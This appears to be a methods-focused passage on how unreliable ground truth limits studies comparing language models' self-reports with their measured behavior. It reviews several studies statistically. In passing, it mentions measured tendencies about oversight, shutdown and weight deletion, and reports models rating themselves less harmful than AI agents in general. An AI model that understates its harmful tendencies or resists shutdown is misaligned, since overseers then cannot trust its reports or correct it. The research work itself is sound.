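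### What an unreliable answer key does to a correlation

Researchers usually test self-knowledge by correlating self-reports with measured behavior. Noise in either one lowers the correlation, an effect called *attenuation*:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ground truth × reliability of self-reports)

Hung's study reached a reliability of about 0.35 for profiles of preferences with five formats and five replicates. If a ground truth has that reliability and the self-reports have a reliability of 0.90, perfect self-knowledge would produce a correlation of √(0.35 × 0.90), or 0.56. A researcher who expected a correlation near 1 would wrongly conclude that the models know themselves only moderately well.

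Noise also raises the number of models a study needs. Suppose the true correlation is 0.60 and the researcher wants an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. The study needs about 28 models if the ground truth is at 0.80 and about 67 if it is at 0.35.

The reliability in the formula has to be measured across the same formats that the claim covers. Agreement between identical runs is often close to 1, so a researcher who uses it instead will find almost no attenuation to correct, and any mismatch caused by the format will look like a failure of self-knowledge.

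Hung's results for single outcomes show how much the correlation between self-reports and measured tendencies can depend on the outcome chosen. The G for human oversight was 0.894, so perfect self-reports with a reliability of 0.90 would correlate with it at 0.90. For shutdown, with a G of 0.305, the correlation would be 0.52. For the deletion of weights, with an estimated G of zero, it would be zero. Someone who scored self-reports on all three could conclude that they are accurate about oversight but not about deletion, when the difference came from the reliability of the tendencies used as ground truth.

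### How often the answer key is right

A correlation is hard to translate into mistakes. It is easier to ask how often the key puts two models in the correct order. The true difference between two randomly chosen models correlates with the measured difference at the square root of the reliability. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two differences have the same sign with probability

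chance of correct order = 1/2 + arcsin(√reliability) / π

Here arcsin gives an angle in radians. The result is 0.50 when the reliability is zero and 1 when it is perfect.

| Reliability of ground truth | Highest correlation with self-reports at 0.90 | Pairs in correct order | Standard error as share of standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.56 | 70% | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 75% | 0.71 |
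| 0.70 | 0.79 | 82% | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 85% | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 93% | 0.22 |

A reliability of 0.70 leaves nearly one in five pairs of models in the wrong order, and getting 95 percent of pairs right requires a reliability of 0.98. Most of the errors involve models with similar scores, so a ground truth can be accurate enough to compare models at the extremes but not models that are close together. In the invented study of 12 models, a single new format with a G of 0.61 would order 79 percent of pairs correctly. The interval for that G, 0.37 to 0.83, corresponds to 71 to 86 percent.

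Researchers often simplify scores into labels, for example by calling every model above the median cautious and every other model bold. A label is correct when the true and measured scores lie on the same side of the median, and the formula for pairs gives the probability of this. At a reliability of 0.35, 70 percent of the labels are correct. A model with perfect self-knowledge would therefore match its label only 70 percent of the time, or 69 percent if its self-reports had a reliability of 0.90. An accuracy of 60 percent is thus about halfway between chance and the best possible result.

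Wrong labels are most common among models that score near the median. At a reliability of 0.50, a model that scores one standard deviation above the median has an 84 percent chance of having a true score above it, while a model that scores only 0.2 standard deviations above has a 58 percent chance. Scoring self-reports against these probabilities would lose less information than treating both labels as equally certain.

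The same limit applies to training. Suppose researchers measure one model's caution in 500 situations, label each situation as above or below the model's median, and fine-tune the model to predict the labels. If the errors are random and the reliability is 0.35, training cannot raise the model's expected accuracy on new situations above 70 percent. If the errors come from the format, training can raise accuracy further, because the model can learn to predict those errors too. It might learn, for example, that it avoids gambles whenever the other option contains the word "guaranteed". An accuracy of 85 percent would then show that the model can predict its answers in that format. To test whether it has learned anything about its disposition, the researchers would need labels from a different format.

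### Self-ratings compared with people's ratings

Juan Manuel Contreras, who wrote *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, derived five traits from the models' own answers to 240 statements: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity (here, adding things like disclaimers and offers to continue). Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday requests. People gave 906 ratings to 300 of these replies, so each model's behavior score is an average of about 37 ratings.

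The split-half reliability of the behavior scores ranged from 0.31 for deference and verbosity to 0.62 for guardedness. Each corrected value is the observed correlation divided by its ceiling. The last column shows the published 95 percent interval with both ends divided by the same ceiling.

| Trait | Observed correlation | Ceiling | Corrected | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.26 | −0.31 to 0.67 |
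| Deference | −0.10 | 0.55 | −0.18 | −0.99 to 0.42 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.78 | −0.18 | −0.63 to 0.21 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.14 | −0.47 to 0.67 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 | −0.32 to 1.26 |

Contreras concludes that noise in the ratings cannot explain the weak results for the first four traits. This is convincing for guardedness, where the ground truth is the most reliable and the interval rules out all but weak self-knowledge. For responsiveness and boldness, the estimates are small but the intervals reach 0.67, so 25 models are too few to rule out fairly good self-knowledge.

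The corrected correlation of 0.71 for verbosity is also uncertain. Its interval extends above 1, which is impossible for a correlation, and would be wider still if it allowed for uncertainty in the reliability, which also comes from only 25 models. The reliability was estimated at 0.31, but by a rough calculation it could be anywhere from zero to about 0.70. A reliability of 0.70 would lower the corrected correlation to 0.48, and a reliability of 0.16 would raise it to 1. Self-rated verbosity also correlated at only 0.12 with the models' word counts, which don't depend on raters. Contreras suggests that the self-ratings track unrequested additions more than length.

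The correlation for guardedness is −0.14 over all 20 requests, but 0.35 over the four that Contreras chose to bring out guardedness. Few models are likely to be guarded when a user asks for a restaurant recommendation, so ratings on the other 16 requests may mostly reflect something else. The estimate of 0.35 comes from only six to nine ratings per model, and its interval runs from −0.05 to 0.62, so Contreras treats it as a hypothesis. Still, it weakens the case that models' self-reports of guardedness are simply wrong.

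The self-ratings may also be a weak measure. Contreras corrected for their variation between runs, which is tiny (the first and last 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or higher). But the models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on written scenarios. The study therefore shows that one way of asking for self-ratings fails to predict the rated behavior, and a different way might predict it better or worse.

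Using language models instead of people as judges would have changed the conclusion about responsiveness. Models' self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with ratings from three leading models but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. Random noise in people's ratings doesn't seem to explain the gap, since correcting for it raises 0.18 only to 0.26. The judges and the models they rated may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. If so, they could agree without being accurate. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is only just significant (p = 0.042), and would not be significant after correcting for testing five traits.

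### Predictions of behavior in nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predictions of their own behavior with measured rates in nine evaluations. Within each evaluation, they correlated the two across conditions, such as different academic subjects. They tested six smaller models, as well as three frontier models with and without reasoning.

They simulated repeated measurements to estimate the reliability of every set of rates and dropped those below 0.50. The remaining sets have ceilings of at least 0.71, so a perfect predictor should correlate with the measured rates at 0.71 or more. These are the average correlations for several kinds of prediction:

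| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, plus its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, from the exact test items | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", from the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, from the same items | 0.35 |
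| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

Sampling noise cannot explain a correlation of 0.04 when other models' behavior predicts the same rates at 0.53. Errors in the answer key are an even weaker explanation for the comparison between 0.24 and 0.28, because both predictions are scored against the same key and random errors lower both correlations in the same proportion. Asking about the model itself might still have a small advantage, but the interval for the difference limits that advantage to 0.03, or about 0.04 after the largest correction the ceilings allow.

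The amount a model could know about itself varies between evaluations. For accuracy in academic subjects, only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to a model. For an agent's violations of airline policy, the estimate was about 97 percent, so failure at self-prediction there is better evidence about self-knowledge. But the final test for that evaluation had only seven conditions, and with so few, a true correlation of zero can easily produce an observed value anywhere between −0.75 and 0.75. The result therefore depends on averaging over many models and evaluations.

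The ceilings don't include format effects, because each evaluation presents its situations in only one format. A model could understand its general behavior but fail to predict a quirk of the test. Showing it the exact items should remove most of this disadvantage in the evaluations that need only one reply. In the agentic evaluations, the items show only the start of a long interaction, so the outcome is hard to predict even for a model that knows its own tendencies.

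Correlations also miss some accurate self-reports. Blandfort and Pawar had to drop nine combinations of model and evaluation because the model never showed the behavior in any test condition. A model that predicted 0 percent there would be exactly right, but the correlation is undefined. In other cases, a model predicted 0 percent throughout although its behavior varied, and they counted those predictions as a correlation of zero. The average error in percentage points, which they also calculate, can distinguish the correct predictions of 0 percent from the incorrect ones.

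One of their results doesn't depend on ground truth. On evaluations where a high rate means more harm, models gave rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than those they gave for AI agents in general. This difference is between two answers from the same model, so it would be just as large if the measured behavior were pure noise.

More sampling could have raised some of the excluded data above the 0.50 reliability cutoff. Five of the six sets dropped for low reliability came from a test of demographic bias, which compares the rates of favorable decisions for two groups. If each rate comes from 50 answers and is near 50 percent, the difference between two rates has a sampling standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the measured differences have a standard deviation of 14 points, the reliability is 1 − 100/196, or 0.49. With 200 answers per group, it would rise to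 0.79. More answers reduce only sampling error, so the researchers would still need to test other formats to find out whether the bias belongs to the model.

### Advice in everyday dilemmas

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues built a test called STAR from questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They turned 155 statements into general advice, such as to see things from the other person's side. From this advice they generated 2,262 usable scenarios in which a user has to choose between following it and doing the opposite. In one, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule.

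Taubenfeld and colleagues checked the link between statement and scenario unusually well. Three people had to confirm that the two actions in a scenario gave opposite evidence about the statement, and this check removed 8 percent of the scenarios. When they deliberately paired 100 scenarios with the wrong statements, the rejection rate rose to 87 percent.

Twenty-five models then rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7 and answered each scenario 20 times in their own words. To avoid cases with an obviously better action, the comparison used only scenarios on which fewer than 70 percent of people agreed. All the models rated themselves below 4 on impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of these scenarios. Self-ratings also often failed to predict which models recommended it most often.

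The mismatch in levels is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rating of 4 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to a fixed share of impulsive recommendations. That share depends on how attractive the impulsive actions are, and people are divided on these scenarios. A model could generally favor thinking before acting and still recommend the quick action in 55 percent of such cases.

The failure to predict the ranking is more informative, but its meaning depends on how reliable that ranking is, which Taubenfeld and colleagues don't discuss. If 200 scenarios per trait remained after filtering, the choice of scenarios would add an error variance of at most 2,500/200 = 12.5 squared percentage points. If the models' true averages had a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability would be at least 0.89, and weak ground truth would explain little of the failure. With a standard deviation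 of 3 points, the reliability could be as low as 0.42. Splitting the scenarios for each trait in half and correlating the models' scores between the halves would show which case is closer.

Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested whether each model, taken separately, acted more in line with the statements it agreed with most. Some of the relationships were negative. Noise is a more plausible explanation here, because each statement has only about 15 scenarios. If a model follows a statement in about half of them, the measured rate has a standard error of about 13 points. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 10 points across statements, the reliability of the measured rates would be 0.37. Taubenfeld and colleagues caution against reading the negative trends as a stable inverse relationship.

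Their prompt may also have created some of the gap. It limited replies to two sentences and required the model to recommend one action, because otherwise most models tended to say that both were possible. The self-ratings could accurately describe the balanced advice that models usually give, in which case the forced recommendations would be the wrong ground truth. To test this, researchers could change the prompt to allow balanced replies on a sample of scenarios and have a judge rate which way each reply leans.

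### A fixed cutoff, a cutoff by use, or no cutoff

Some researchers would set one minimum level of agreement, such as 0.80, for every tendency that serves as ground truth. This rule is easy to check, and a researcher can't relax it after seeing the results. It also prevents the worst mistake, scoring self-reports against numbers that are mostly noise.

A response bias can satisfy the rule and then look like self-knowledge. Suppose the key and the self-reports both come from rating scales, and in each, 70 percent of the variance comes from the same habit of choosing high numbers, 20 percent from something specific to that measure, and 10 percent from noise between runs. Both have a run-to-run reliability of 0.90. They correlate at 0.70, or 0.78 after correction, even though the self-reports carry no information about the trait. Defenders of a fixed cutoff can reply that the coefficient should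 come from formats in which the bias and the disposition push scores in opposite directions, so that the bias counts as error. This solves most of the problem, but the same measurement can still pass or fail depending on how much the other models in the sample differ.

A high coefficient doesn't protect against scoring mistakes either. In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras failed to reverse-score some items before comparing self-ratings with behavior. For guardedness, these scores correlated at −0.42 with the correct ones and produced a positive relationship with behavior that later disappeared. The reliability coefficients were still high because Contreras had calculated them from correctly reversed items.

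Setting the cutoff by use, as Nunnally did, starts from the mistake that the researcher wants to avoid. To find the reliability needed for a given share p of correct orderings or labels, one can turn the formula around:

required reliability = sin²(π × (p − 1/2))

This gives 0.50 for 75 percent correct, 0.79 for 85 percent and 0.90 for 90 percent. A claim about level needs a margin in percentage points instead. In the earlier example of one model measured in ten formats, the standard deviation between formats was 0.15. About 35 randomly drawn formats would be needed to estimate that model's average rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. A researcher would need at least that many to score the model's stated rate as wrong whenever it differed from the measured average by 5 points.

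Critics of this approach worry that it gives researchers too much freedom. A researcher who finds a reliability of 0.55 can decide afterward that they only wanted a rough ranking. Other people may reuse the scores for a purpose that needs 0.90. Researchers can deal with the first problem by stating the use and the cutoff before collecting data. Publishing the variance components lets later users work out whether the data are reliable enough for their purpose.

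A researcher can also skip the cutoff and estimate the true behavior, the true self-reports and the correlation between them in one statistical model. An unreliable key then produces a wide interval around the correlation instead of a misleadingly low estimate. This approach keeps all the data, including a key with a reliability of 0.65 that a minimum of 0.70 would exclude.

The main objection to correcting for attenuation is that it can overstate a relationship. The correction divides by an estimated reliability, so an estimate that is too low makes the result too high, as may have happened with verbosity. The correction also assumes that errors in the self-reports and the behavior scores are unrelated. If both share a response bias, the correlation is already too high, and the correction enlarges it further. Lance and colleagues repeat Paul Muchinsky's warning that researchers still have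 to measure well even when they can correct for unreliability.

Analysts can partly answer this objection by recalculating the reliability and the correlation together in every bootstrap sample and, when the design allows, including a separate term for response bias. If the resulting interval covers most of the possible range, the study is inconclusive, which seems better than a confident result obtained by passing a threshold. The interval doesn't help someone mark a particular self-report as right or wrong, though, and that is hard to do without choosing a maximum error in advance.

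Even a rule based on uncertainty can work poorly if researchers apply it mechanically. Blandfort and Pawar first kept only data for which the lower end of the interval around the ceiling was high enough. This mostly removed evaluations with few conditions, including some with high estimated ceilings, so they switched to filtering on the estimated ceiling itself.

For scoring self-reports, it seems best to choose a cutoff based on how the scores will be used and to report an interval for the final result. Suppose self-reports with a reliability of 0.90 correlate at 0.40 with a key whose reliability is 0.61, the single-format value in the invented study of 12 models. The corrected correlation is 0.54, and its interval runs from −0.30 to beyond 1 even if both reliabilities are known exactly. A researcher who applied the 0.70 rule would blame the key, because its reliability is below 0.70. But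 even with a perfect key and the same true correlation, 12 models would leave an interval from about −0.09 to 0.88, so the study needs more models as well as more formats.
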